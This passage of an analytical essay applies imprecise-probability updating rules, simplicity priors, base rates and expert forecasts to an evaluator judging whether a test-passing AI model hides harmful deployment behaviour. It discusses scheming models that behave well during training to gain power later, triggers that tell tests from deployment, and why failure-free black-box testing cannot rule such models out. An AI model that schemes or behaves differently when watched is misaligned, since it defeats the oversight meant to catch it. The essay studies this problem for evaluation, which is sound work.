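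Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, also economists, used a relative threshold. A member of the set stays if the probability it gave the evidence is at least some fraction of the highest probability any member gave it. If the fraction is one tenth, the vacuous range for O doesn't change until the twenty-second pass, but after fifty passes it runs only from 0 to about 0.047. The order of the results makes no difference if the evaluator applies the rule to the whole record and the original set each time.

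For the coin, the same rule narrows the forecasts after 500 heads in 1,000 flips to between about 0.466 and 0.534. But it also discards the uniform prior, Beta(1,1), because the flips were about twenty-five times as probable under priors that were already nearly certain of a fair coin. The rule therefore favours priors that were concentrated from the start near what turned out to be the right value over priors that were spread out, which is odd if the set was meant to represent ignorance.

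Cheng (2019), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, proposes shrinking the whole set toward the members that gave the evidence the highest probability. How far it shrinks depends on a parameter for the person's willingness to discard priors. At one extreme the set doesn't shrink and the rule is memberwise conditioning, and at the other it is the maximum-likelihood rule. With the parameter halfway between, a vacuous range for O, from 0 to 1 with endpoints included, shrinks to 0 to 0.5 before the members update. But it shrinks by the same amount whether there has been one pass or fifty, because the parameter doesn't depend on how strong the evidence is.

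*Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating* applies the idea to someone who has one main prior and a set of other plausible ones. The person first revises the main prior within the plausible set by maximum likelihood, and then applies Bayes' rule. This two-step rule partly describes behaviour, since it accommodates most of the commonly observed biases in people's reasoning about probability.

### Why these rules cannot choose between H and B

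All the discarding rules select members by the probability they gave to the evidence. In the running example, a member's probability for fifty passes is

p(B) + p(H) + 0.5 × 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.00515 ≈ 0.503

The members divide the first 0.5 between B and H differently, but this doesn't affect the sum, so they all have the same likelihood. The maximum-likelihood rule therefore keeps them all, as does any relative threshold, and Cheng's rule doesn't narrow the set either. The odds of H against B still run from 1:9 to 2:3.

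Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019) point out in *Estimation under Ambiguity* that this holds generally for models with unidentified parameters: if all the priors agree about the part of the model that fixes the probabilities of the data, they all give the data the same probability. Memberwise conditioning, the maximum-likelihood rule and a related rule based on hypothesis testing then produce the same posteriors.

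The tie depends on the members' agreement about O. Suppose instead that their credences in O range from 0.2 to 0.8. A member with credence 0.2 in O assigns the fifty passes a probability of about 0.80, while a member with credence 0.8 assigns them only about 0.20. The rules now discard some members, and the effect on H and B depends on how the members' views about O are related to their views about H. The table shows the credence in H after fifty passes, given that the model isn't openly harmful.

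| Pattern among the members | Memberwise conditioning | At least half the highest probability | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views about H unrelated to views about O | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.40 |
| Higher credence in O goes with a larger share for H | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Higher credence in O goes with a smaller share for H | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.40 |

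In the second row, some members reflect more suspicion of the developer in general, so they give more credence to every kind of harm. H's share of the remaining credence rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.4 as the credence in O rises from 0.2 to 0.8. In the third row, the members with low credence in O reflect the view that harmful models usually manage to hide the harm, and the share falls from 0.4 to 0.1. Both patterns are reasonable. Yet the maximum-likelihood rule requires one evaluator to settle on 0.1 and the other on 0.4 after the same fifty passes.

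The passes are evidence about O, and conditioning on them has already lowered every member's credence in O. Using them again to choose between members' credences in H assumes that members that predicted the tests better are also more accurate about the other kind of harm. There would be some reason to assume this if the members represented real forecasters with a common source of skill. An evaluator who believes it can build it into each member's prior, as with the old and new training recipes, and ordinary conditioning will then give it the right weight. A correlation that exists only across the members, and isn't in any member's prior, isn't a reason to prefer any of them.

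### Weights and levels of confidence

In 1982, Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed a less drastic approach than either keeping or discarding each member of the set. As Vallinder describes it, each member has a weight representing how well the evidence supports it, and the weights change as evidence arrives. A person can then learn even if the range of credences never narrows.

One natural way to do this is to multiply each member's weight by the probability it assigned to the evidence. Suppose the evaluator has a vacuous prior for O and initially spreads the weight evenly over all credences from 0 to 1. After fifty passes the range is still 0 to 1, but the share of the weight held by members whose credence in O remains above 0.1 has fallen from 4.4 per cent to about 0.24 per cent. The evaluator can reasonably ignore those members without having declared them irrational at the start.

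However, numerical weights can turn a credal set back into a single prior. Averaging the members with even weights gives O a credence of exactly 0.5 before the tests, the same credence a precise Bayesian relying on indifference would assign. Someone who rejected that number as arbitrary should also ask what justifies the even weights.

Richard Bradley, whom Vallinder also discusses, suggests ranking probability judgements by how confident a person is in them, which avoids assigning exact weights. After 500 heads in 1,000 flips, someone could be more confident that the probability of heads is between 0.48 and 0.52 than that it is above 0.6. *Updating Confidence in Beliefs* (Hill 2019) bases an updating rule on a similar idea. Under this rule, when new information arrives, people should give up only the conditional beliefs they are less confident in. Memberwise conditioning and the maximum-likelihood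 rule are special cases of Hill's rule, but his rule avoids the trouble they have when a person starts from complete ignorance.

Hibshman and Weninger (2021), in *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, use a hierarchy of credal sets to represent imprecise confidence about imprecise confidence. They present this as a first step toward addressing inertia and dilation. They conjecture that if the higher-order sets contain every possible probability function, the confidences at the highest level converge on an even distribution over the original set, with evenness defined by total variation distance. Finite simulations support the conjecture but don't prove it.

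In the running example, such a distribution would be spread evenly over prior credences in H from 0.05 to 0.20. Its average is 0.125 before the tests and about 0.249 after fifty passes. This increase doesn't answer the evaluator's question, because the passes multiply every member's weight by the same 0.503. The relative weights therefore don't change, and the average share for H among models that aren't openly harmful is 0.25 both before and after. Similarly, an evaluator who ranks the possible shares by confidence may have good reasons to be more confident in some than in others, but the passes don't provide those reasons.

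### Replacing priors with known frequencies

Peden argues that people who want their beliefs to reflect only their evidence should replace memberwise conditioning with a system developed by the philosopher Henry Kyburg. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* presents Kyburg's probabilities as measures of how strongly a person's total evidence supports a conclusion. They are based on known frequencies and require no priors. If the only relevant evidence is that between 90 and 95 per cent of swans are white, the probability that a particular swan is white is the interval from 0.90 to 0.95.

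Usually a person knows several relevant frequencies, and Kyburg has rules for choosing among them. If the swan is Australian, and only 1 to 5 per cent of Australian swans are white, the frequency for the narrower class takes precedence. When one interval lies inside another, his Precision rule selects the shorter one, and this removes inertia. Someone with no evidence about a swan still knows that the frequency of white in the class containing only that swan is either 0 or 1, so the starting interval is 0 to 1, as it is for Joyce. But any informative frequency gives a shorter interval, which replaces it.

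In Peden's example, a person who knows nothing about a pack of tarot cards has an interval of 0 to 1 for drawing a Fool. When they learn that 90 per cent of the cards are Fools, they move straight to 0.9, even if they don't know how someone will choose the card. A follower of Joyce would first need evidence that the choice was random. Kyburg lets people use samples by provisionally accepting that a frequency lies within a confidence interval. After 500 heads in 1,000 flips, the usual 95 per cent interval is about 0.47 to 0.53, which can replace 0 to 1 as the credence in heads on the next flip.

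Peden prefers this to Rinard's solution, which denies that ignorance ever calls for a range from 0 to 1. He objects that no evidence determines where a smaller range should stop. He also argues that if every toss has a probability of at most 1 − δ of landing on one side, a very long run on that side must have a very low probability, despite the lack of evidence against it. The first objection is sound, but the second holds only if the tosses are independent. A credence function in the set that assigns a probability of 0.99 to the coin having two heads must assign at least 0.99 to any run of heads, however long.

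The main drawback of Kyburg's system is that it conflicts with conditioning. The philosopher Isaac Levi showed that there may be no conditional probability function whose values always stay inside Kyburg's intervals. Peden accepts that this makes the intervals unattractive as a guide to ideally rational decisions, although Kyburg disagreed. Peden also acknowledges that successfully extending the accuracy arguments for conditioning to imprecise credences would undermine Kyburg's way of updating. Anyone using the system must also recalculate from their entire evidence each time, so Peden suggests memberwise conditioning as a practical approximation.

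The evaluator ends up with a wider range than before. The evaluator can use the fifty passes to estimate how often this model passes tests, but not how often models that pass turn out to be harmful in deployment. Without some such frequency, the interval for H is 0 to 1, and even the original range of 0.05 to 0.20 is unjustified unless frequencies support it.

Kyburg does not allow words such as "true" to define a reference class. Without this restriction, the probability of H would seem to be 0.5 once testing has excluded O, because exactly one of H and B is then true and the frequency of truths in the pair is 1/2. The philosopher Roger White used reasoning of this kind to argue that relying on frequencies leads back to the principle of indifference. Kyburg's restriction keeps the interval for H wide, but its justification is an existing opposition to that principle.

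### A neighbourhood around one prior

Like Giacomini and Kitagawa, Giacomini and colleagues keep a single prior for the revisable part of the model. But they narrow the set of priors for the unrevisable part from all priors to those close enough to a benchmark prior that the researcher finds reasonable but doesn't fully trust.

They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, under the alternative prior, of the logarithm of its ratio to the benchmark. In the running example, let the benchmark for H, given that the model isn't openly harmful, be 0.25. The divergence of an alternative value s is

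s ln(s/0.25) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/0.75)

The researcher chooses a maximum divergence, or radius. A radius of 0.01 allows values of s from about 0.19 to 0.31, and 0.05 allows values from about 0.12 to 0.39. As the radius grows without limit, the range approaches 0 to 1. All of these ranges stay the same after fifty passes.

This is useful when a researcher has some outside knowledge but not enough to settle on one prior. Economists, for example, have used earlier studies of individuals to set a prior for how strongly labour supply responds to wages, giving 90 per cent probability to values between 0.1 and 2.2. A researcher might trust those studies for the rough location of the answer but not for the exact shape of the prior distribution. The radius has no natural scale, so Giacomini and colleagues suggest choosing it by considering what range of prior averages seems credible for a quantity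 the researcher knows something about.

They then recommend the estimate whose worst expected loss over the neighbourhood is smallest. In the poll with 20 per cent refusals, suppose the loss is squared error and the radius is unlimited. With a very large sample, the recommended estimate of support is 0.58, the midpoint between 0.48 and 0.68. The pollster can report 0.58 without claiming that the poll has ruled out 0.50. An evaluator could choose a safe course of action in the same way, while the disagreement about H remains as wide as the radius allows.

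### Whether a cure may go beyond the evidence

Vallinder thinks that any way of avoiding widespread inertia presents defenders of imprecise credences, such as Joyce, with a dilemma. They can add constraints until the one rational set of priors is narrow enough to allow learning, or they can allow several sets. The first option resembles objective Bayesianism, which picks out one prior on grounds other than evidence, and the second resembles subjective Bayesianism, which leaves the choice to the individual. Either way, people draw conclusions that their evidence doesn't require, which was Joyce's complaint about precise credences. Changing the updating rule doesn't avoid the problem, because discarding a member of the set for falling below a threshold also goes beyond the evidence.

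Vallinder also offers the most promising reply. Any view that avoids inertia has to go beyond the evidence somewhere, so the fault of precise Bayesianism must be that it requires people to go much further than necessary. People may go less far, and how far is partly a matter of taste. But imprecise credences then become permissible but not required for the urn of unknown colours, so they lose much of their advantage over the subjective Bayesian's single number.

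It is also unclear how large a step is too large. If evidence about an urn is too thin to support a credence of exactly 0.5, it is presumably too thin to support a range from 0.4999 to 0.5001. Defenders can say that some credences are plainly too precise even if nobody can state the boundary, just as many precise Bayesians think some priors are irrational but cannot say exactly which. Vallinder replies that defenders should at least show that none of the sets they permit leads to widespread inertia.

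The appeal to taste is convincing for the coin, because the choice matters less as the flips accumulate. After 500 heads in 1,000 flips, someone who sets λ_max at 10 has a range of 0.495 to 0.505, and someone who sets it at 250 has a range of 0.4 to 0.6. After 100,000 flips, half of them heads, all their forecasts are within 0.002 of one half. But if one evaluator limits H's share to between 0.1 and 0.4, and another limits it to between 0.2 and 0.3, they will disagree as much after a million passes as they did at the start. The tests can never show either of them that their step was too large, so a preference for bold or cautious conclusions is not enough to justify it.

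## Narrowing by simplicity, base rates and expert judgement

Few people take seriously the idea that the world began five minutes ago, and many would call it needlessly complicated. It has to stipulate every fossil and memory separately, whereas a few long processes would explain them all if the world were older. An evaluator might similarly object that H adds a trigger and a second pattern of behaviour to an otherwise benign model. If that is a good reason to lower the odds of H against B, then simplicity can shift those odds even though the passes could not.

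### Weighting hypotheses by description length

The usual way to make simplicity exact is to write each hypothesis as a computer program. The length in bits of the shortest such program is the hypothesis's Kolmogorov complexity, K. The hypothesis gets a prior weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit halves its weight. Choosing a programming language fixes K for both H and B, and so gives a single value for the within-class odds.

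Suppose H needs five more bits than B in one language, but changing the language can shift the difference by three bits either way. The table shows the results when the credence in O again starts at 0.5.

| Extra bits for H | Odds of H against B | H's share of the class | Credence in harm after fifty passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1:4 | 0.200 | 0.204 |
| 5 | 1:32 | 0.030 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 1:256 | 0.004 | 0.009 |

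The new range for H's share is about 0.2 wide, while the original range, 0.1 to 0.4, was 0.3 wide. If the developer's limit for release is a credence in harm of 0.25, the committee would be split after fifty passes under the original range, but every member would support release under the new one.

But the odds now differ by a factor of 64 between the extremes, compared with six before. The range of shares looks narrow only because a five-bit difference pushes every share towards zero. If H needed two more bits than B, the same three-bit shift would give shares from 0.03 to 0.67. With a three-bit shift, the new range is narrower than the old one only if H needs at least 4.2 more bits than B. The spread in the odds would be less than sixfold only if the languages agreed to within about 1.3 bits either way.

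Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that complexities in any two languages differ only by a constant, the amount needed for one language to describe the other. This constant can be arbitrarily large, and deciding which languages count as reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

Evidence can make up for the constant when hypotheses predict different things. If the urn from the first section is mostly black, each draw favours the true hypothesis by about 0.53 bits on average, so six draws typically outweigh a three-bit difference due to the choice of language. A passed test doesn't change the odds between H and B, so those odds will always depend on that choice.

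Defenders of the method can insist that people choose a language before they see any data, since otherwise someone could always construct one in which a strange explanation of the record is very short. They can also point out that describing such a language in an ordinary one takes a long program. These are good reasons to exclude contrived languages, but they don't help much with a shift of three bits, which two ordinary languages could easily produce.

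### Whether simplicity tracks the truth

Ordinary induction seems to need a preference for simplicity, which is a reason to take simplicity seriously even though it depends on the choice of language. Every green emerald observed so far fits the hypothesis that emeralds will turn blue tomorrow, but most people reject it because it posits a change without any reason. H also posits a change, from good behaviour in tests to bad behaviour in deployment, but this change could come about in known ways, such as overfitting to regularities in the tests.

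The kind of simplicity also matters. Description length measures how briefly a hypothesis can be written down, but training produces a model by adjusting the numbers in a neural network, so the relevant measure is how easily training produces a behaviour. A trigger might take five bits to write in a programming language and require almost no change to the network, because the network already distinguishes tests from other conversations for some harmless reason. Description length is a guide to whether H is true only if training favours the same kind of simplicity, which is an empirical question.

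Armstrong and Mindermann describe a problem in which simplicity gives either no answer or a bad one. They imagine a machine that knows exactly how a person would act in every situation and tries to work out what the person wants. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function, which represents the person's preferences, and a planner, which turns those preferences into actions and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A woman who always picks the chocolate cake may love chocolate and choose well, or hate it and choose as badly as possible.

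The two explanations are about equally complex, because reversing both the preferences and the planner takes only a short piece of code. A simplicity prior therefore doesn't rule out the second explanation. If the reversal adds three bits, the odds that she hates chocolate are 1:8, and watching her eat more cake will never change them, because both explanations predict that she will eat it.

Other bad explanations may be even simpler than the realistic one. One pairs a reward function of zero everywhere with a planner that ignores rewards and produces the observed behaviour. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 otherwise, with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward. Neither needs the detailed account of human error that a realistic explanation includes. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the ranking depends on the language, since someone could design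 a language that encodes the realistic explanation as "0". They conclude that a machine needs assumptions about people's preferences or mistakes that it cannot get from behaviour alone. People seem to share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

Their result doesn't directly apply to the evaluator's problem, because H and B behave differently, though only in deployment. It is more relevant to inferring what a model wants. Even a complete record of good behaviour, including in deployment, combined with a simplicity prior, would not be enough to determine that.

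### What training is likely to produce

Scheming is one way for H to be true. A scheming model behaves well during training as part of a plan to gain power later. *Scheming AIs* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, examines the reasons for expecting this. These reasons concern what training produces, so they could change the odds before any testing starts.

One of them is the counting argument. A model with almost any long-term goal might have a reason to behave well until it has more power, whereas a model that behaves well for other reasons needs a much more specific goal. There are therefore many more possible schemers than non-schemers. The strict version assumes that all the goals are equally likely, which makes scheming very probable. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, on which scheming deserves substantial weight because there are so many ways to become a schemer, unless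 there is some reason to think that training avoids it.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that a parallel argument would prove that neural networks cannot learn. Far more functions fit only the training data than fit both the training data and new data, so counting alone would predict that every network overfits. Yet networks routinely generalize well. Alex Turner (TurnTrout) also attacked counting arguments, in a memo inspired by a draft of their essay.

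Counting the versions of a hypothesis is of little use without knowing the weight of each. Suppose H comes in 32 versions with different triggers, and each takes five more bits to describe than B. Each version then has 1/32 of B's weight, so H's share is 0.03 with one version and 0.5 with all 32. If each version took ten more bits, all 32 together would have a share of only 0.03. Nobody has measured how training weights the versions.

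*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a later post, gives the general pattern that if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Much of the debate since 2024 has been about whether deep learning gives us such a reason. Some people who worry about scheming have conceded that the strict version of the argument is very weak, because a uniform prior over goals is a bad model of training. Others reply that it was sensible to expect overfitting before researchers learned to prevent it, and that nobody has yet learned to prevent scheming. This reply is only partly convincing, since large networks often generalize well without special techniques to prevent overfitting.

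A better reply is that generalizing usually means doing well on new data that resemble the training data. An overfitted network does badly on such data, but a model of type H does not. The success of deep learning is therefore good evidence against O but much weaker evidence for or against H.

An experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues is closer to the evaluator's problem. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, so it had learned the wrong one of two goals that fit its training equally well. But putting the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels largely corrected this, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that good goals are such a small fraction of the possible goals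 that training will almost never produce one.

Carlsmith also considers whether training favours schemers because their goals can be simpler. A schemer can have any of a wide range of goals, so training can find a very simple one. He thinks the advantage may be quite small, because a capable model already has a detailed picture of the world, including concepts such as "what the user wants". Using one of these concepts as a goal adds little complexity.

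Speed, by contrast, counts against scheming, because a schemer has to work out that behaving well now will serve its later aims and predict what good behaviour will involve. This extra reasoning might reduce its reward by using effort that could go into the task, or training might favour faster computation for its own sake. Carlsmith doubts that "simplicity against speed" is the right way to divide up the problem. Without measurements of either effect, we cannot say which is larger.

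Carlsmith gave a probability of about 25 per cent that ordinary training methods would produce a schemer, given a goal-directed model sophisticated enough to scheme. This would fall inside the evaluator's range for H's share. But the estimate is subjective, and he regards experiments as the most promising source of further evidence. The arguments make it unreasonable to put H's share very close to 0 or 1, but they don't provide a way to choose between 0.1 and 0.4.

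### Looking for a base rate

Doctors and insurers avoid much of this difficulty by starting with frequencies. If 3 per cent of people with a certain test result are ill, 3 per cent is a sensible starting probability that the next person with that result is ill. To do the same for H, an evaluator needs earlier models that passed similar tests and whose later behaviour is known.

Suppose there were 200 such models and none did hidden harm. Under the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2, this evidence would narrow the credence that the next model is of type H to between 0 and about 0.01. But perhaps only 20 of the 200 were capable enough to distinguish tests from deployment. If the evaluator counts only those, the upper limit rises to 2/22, or about 0.09. If the new model is more capable than all 200, there may be no earlier models in its reference class, in which case the range is again 0 to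 1.

The calculation also assumes that the evaluator knows which earlier models were harmless. A model that causes harm only when a rare opportunity arises would have a clean record so far, so the record is an imperfect measurement of harmlessness. Piatti and colleagues' theorem implies that the upper end of the range would then stay at 1 unless the evaluator excluded extreme priors.

Other reference classes come from human behaviour, such as employees who commit fraud after passing a probationary period. How often employees do this depends on human motives and the risk of punishment, and it is unclear why the rate for trained networks should be similar.

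The same difficulty affects forecasts of catastrophe from AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, which they republished in October 2026, that such forecasts do not come from any validated model or method and may be no more than guesses. They complain that policymakers see a number such as 10 per cent and assume that it was calculated from something like an insurer's table. They have no objection to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a forecasting panel on AI.

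### The case for and against a best guess

An evaluator with no decisive principle and no base rate can still ask which number in the range seems best. Defenders of best guesses think this is unavoidable. If a developer should release a model only when the credence in harm is below 0.25, releasing it seems to reveal a credence below 0.25. Giving only a range also seems to discard information. Someone who finds a share of 0.2 more plausible than 0.39 could weight the members of the range accordingly and average them.

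Defenders of imprecise credences reply that the weights would need justifying too, and that even with equal weights the average depends on the scale used. In the simplicity example, the midpoint between shares of 0.004 and 0.20 is 0.10. The midpoint between two and eight extra bits is five, which corresponds to a share of 0.03. A developer with a limit of 0.05 would hold the model back on the first calculation and release it on the second.

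They also deny that a choice has to reveal a belief. Suppose the evaluator's credence in harm were exactly 0.25. Any small piece of good news, such as a fact that multiplied the odds of H by 0.9, would then settle the matter in favour of release. But if the credences run from 0.10 to 0.40, the same fact only shifts the range to between 0.09 and 0.38, and the evaluator is as undecided as before. People facing hard choices often stay undecided after small improvements like this.

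On a common decision rule for imprecise credences, one action is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every credence function in the set. If the ranking differs between credence functions, both actions are permissible, and the evaluator can choose between them on other grounds, such as a duty not to expose the public to a risk it hasn't accepted. Critics object that this permits far too much when the range of credences is wide. The rule still forbids releasing a model that has just failed a test, because every credence function in the set then assigns probability 1 to the model being harmful. Whether it forbids enough in the remaining cases depends on how good the other grounds are.

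The best argument for precise probabilities is their track record. Superforecasters, who have proved unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments, give exact probabilities for political and economic events and do clearly better than chance. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. If 20 of 100 models turned out to be of type H, a forecaster who had given each a probability of 0.25 would average 0.1625, close to the 0.16 for the best constant forecast, 0.20, and well below the 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5. A rough best guess can therefore be quite useful, and a forecaster who never gives a number misses the chance to learn from the scores.

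Defenders of imprecise credences can accept all this for questions that resolve often enough to provide feedback. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who identified superforecasters, found that experts' accuracy declined towards chance about five years ahead. A good record of forecasting next year's elections is some reason to trust a person's judgement about H, but it is hard to say how strong a reason. An evaluator who must give one number can reasonably give 0.25, provided that its users also see the range it came from.

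### Forecasters who shared their reasons and still disagreed

Experts might narrow the range by talking to each other. The economist Robert Aumann proved that rational Bayesians with identical priors must agree if their posteriors and their rationality are common knowledge among them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of identical priors problematic for practical disagreements, and the members of the evaluator's committee start with different priors. Researchers can test whether real experts converge anyway.

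In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked specialists and superforecasters to estimate the probability of various threats to humanity and gave them incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither group had materially changed the other's views.

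A second study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, focused on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven domain experts who were worried about AI. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, debated online and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

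| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried | 25% | 20% |

The odds implied by the two medians differed by a factor of about 330 at the start and about 210 at the end. The debate may have contributed little to this modest convergence, because many participants didn't attribute their changes to arguments they had heard during the project. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the remaining disagreement, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

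The participants also looked for cruxes, the questions resolving by 2030 that would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the median pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that people who disagree this much probably won't find any single question that would bring them together, because if there were one they would already disagree less.

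Much of the disagreement was about priors. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The worried group used a different reference class, in which the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and many large mammals died out. The groups also disagreed about how much the arguments they shared should count. The worried participants gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted real demonstrations of danger. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on interviews about AI from a popular podcast, similarly traces disagreements about existential risk to different assumptions about causes.

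The two groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within the next thousand years. The worried group's median probability was 40 per cent, and the sceptics' was 30 per cent. They also disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

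Karger and colleagues think it more likely that their participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views than that they weighed the evidence as Bayesians would, especially on questions so distant that nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support of this, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. If this is right, part of the range of forecasts reflects motivated thinking, and an evaluator shouldn't treat every expert's number as a reasonable prior.

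Stubbornness also occurs outside debates about AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents. In about 34 per cent of the answers, the scholars reported a change of belief, in 24 per cent they reported none, and in 41 per cent they said it was complicated.

If experts disagree, an evaluator could give more weight to those with the best record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* tested this idea on the 2022 tournament, after 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. Superforecasters and domain experts had both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts had given it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in 2025. Over all the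 resolved questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views about long-term risk. The record so far therefore gives an evaluator little reason to prefer either side.

Pooling the forecasts did improve accuracy, with the median forecast beating the typical individual's by about one standard deviation. But in the study of 22 people, the researchers deliberately recruited equal numbers of sceptical and worried participants, so a pooled figure would largely reflect whom they invited. Wider surveys have a similar spread. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites one from December 2024 in which the middle half of AI researchers gave extinction or extreme disempowerment a probability between 1 and 25 per cent.

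The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, offers a little more hope of narrowing. It asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. For the years to 2100, the median expert's answer was 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. By 2030 everyone will be able to see how fast AI has progressed, so any disagreement that comes from different expectations about speed should shrink, but people may still disagree about how dangerous rapid progress would be.

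AI systems now make such forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard of catastrophic risk estimates from several leading models. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that they did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. It is still unknown how far their accuracy extends to less ordinary questions. Their accuracy on H would be especially hard to check, because while a model is waiting for a rare opportunity to do harm, there is no outcome to score forecasts against.

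## How much failure-free testing shows when predictions differ slightly

Simplicity and expert judgement would matter less if test results could shift the odds between H and B. In the running example they can't, because both kinds of model are certain to pass every test, which is a strong assumption about the harmful kind. If a model of type H instead occasionally mistook a test for deployment and failed it, say once in 100,000 tests, a long enough run of passes would strongly favour B.

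If a model fails each test independently with probability e, its chance of passing m tests in a row is (1 − e)ᵐ, which is close to exp(−me) when e is small. To have a probability of 1 − h of seeing at least one failure, an evaluator therefore needs about ln(1/h)/e tests. For e = 0.00001, a 95 per cent chance requires ln(20)/0.00001, or about 300,000 tests, and a 99 per cent chance requires about 460,000. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) derives the same formula for AI systems that misbehave only on rare inputs.

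The table applies this failure rate to the committee, leaving O aside.

| Passes | Likelihood ratio for H against B | Credence in H |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.100 to 0.400 |
| 50 | 0.9995 | 0.100 to 0.400 |
| 10,000 | 0.905 | 0.091 to 0.376 |
| 100,000 | 0.368 | 0.039 to 0.197 |
| 300,000 | 0.050 | 0.006 to 0.032 |

After 300,000 passes, the disagreement hardly matters for most decisions.

But nobody knows e. If it were one in ten million, the same confidence would take 30 million tests. An evaluator who can't rule out any positive value of e, however small, can't say how many passes would be enough. They need some opinion about e, and they may have no grounds for a precise one.

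### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers who assess the software that shuts down nuclear reactors have the same problem. They want to know the probability that the software will fail when needed, but it usually passes every test. A standard Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior over that probability. When the data contain few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior's shape, which the engineers can rarely defend.

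Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires the assessor to state only the parts of the prior that the evidence justifies. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) lists typical examples, such as a level of confidence that the failure probability is below some target or exactly zero. The method then applies memberwise conditioning to all priors that fit those statements and reports the worst result.

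Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that a system never fails, and has no view about how often it fails if it can fail. The system then passes 10,000 independent tests. What is the highest failure rate the assessor should now expect?

The worst prior puts the remaining 0.1 on a single failure rate, q. After n passes, the expected failure rate is

0.1 × q(1 − q)ⁿ / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)ⁿ]

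The expected failure rate is highest when q is about 1/n. If q were much larger, the system would almost certainly have failed by now, so the passes nearly rule that out. A much smaller q remains quite possible but adds almost nothing to the expected rate. For n = 10,000, the maximum is at a q of about 0.000104. A system with that failure rate has a 35 per cent chance of passing all the tests, so the credence in it falls only from 0.1 to 0.038. The expected failure rate is then 0.038 × 0.000104, or about 4 in a million.

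Before testing, the worst case was that the system would fail every time if it could fail at all, which gave an expected failure rate of 0.1. The passes narrowed the range of expected rates from 0–0.1 to 0–0.000004. Ten times as many passes would lower the upper end about tenfold.

The credence that the system never fails behaves quite differently. After n passes it is

0.9 / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)ⁿ]

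This is smallest when q is close to zero. A flawed system that fails once in a billion tests is almost as likely as a perfect one to pass 10,000 tests, so the credence in perfection stays very close to 0.9. More passes don't help, because for any number of tests there is a failure rate too small for them to detect. The range for this credence has widened, since every prior in the set assigned perfection exactly 0.9, and now some of the credences are close to 1 while others have barely moved.

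Failure-free tests therefore narrow the estimate of the failure rate without changing the lowest credence that the system never fails. The tests can't exclude a very small failure rate, because it predicts almost the same results as a rate of zero. Allowing for such a rate barely changes the estimate, for the same reason, but any rate above zero would make the claim that the system never fails false.

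### The worst case depends on the question

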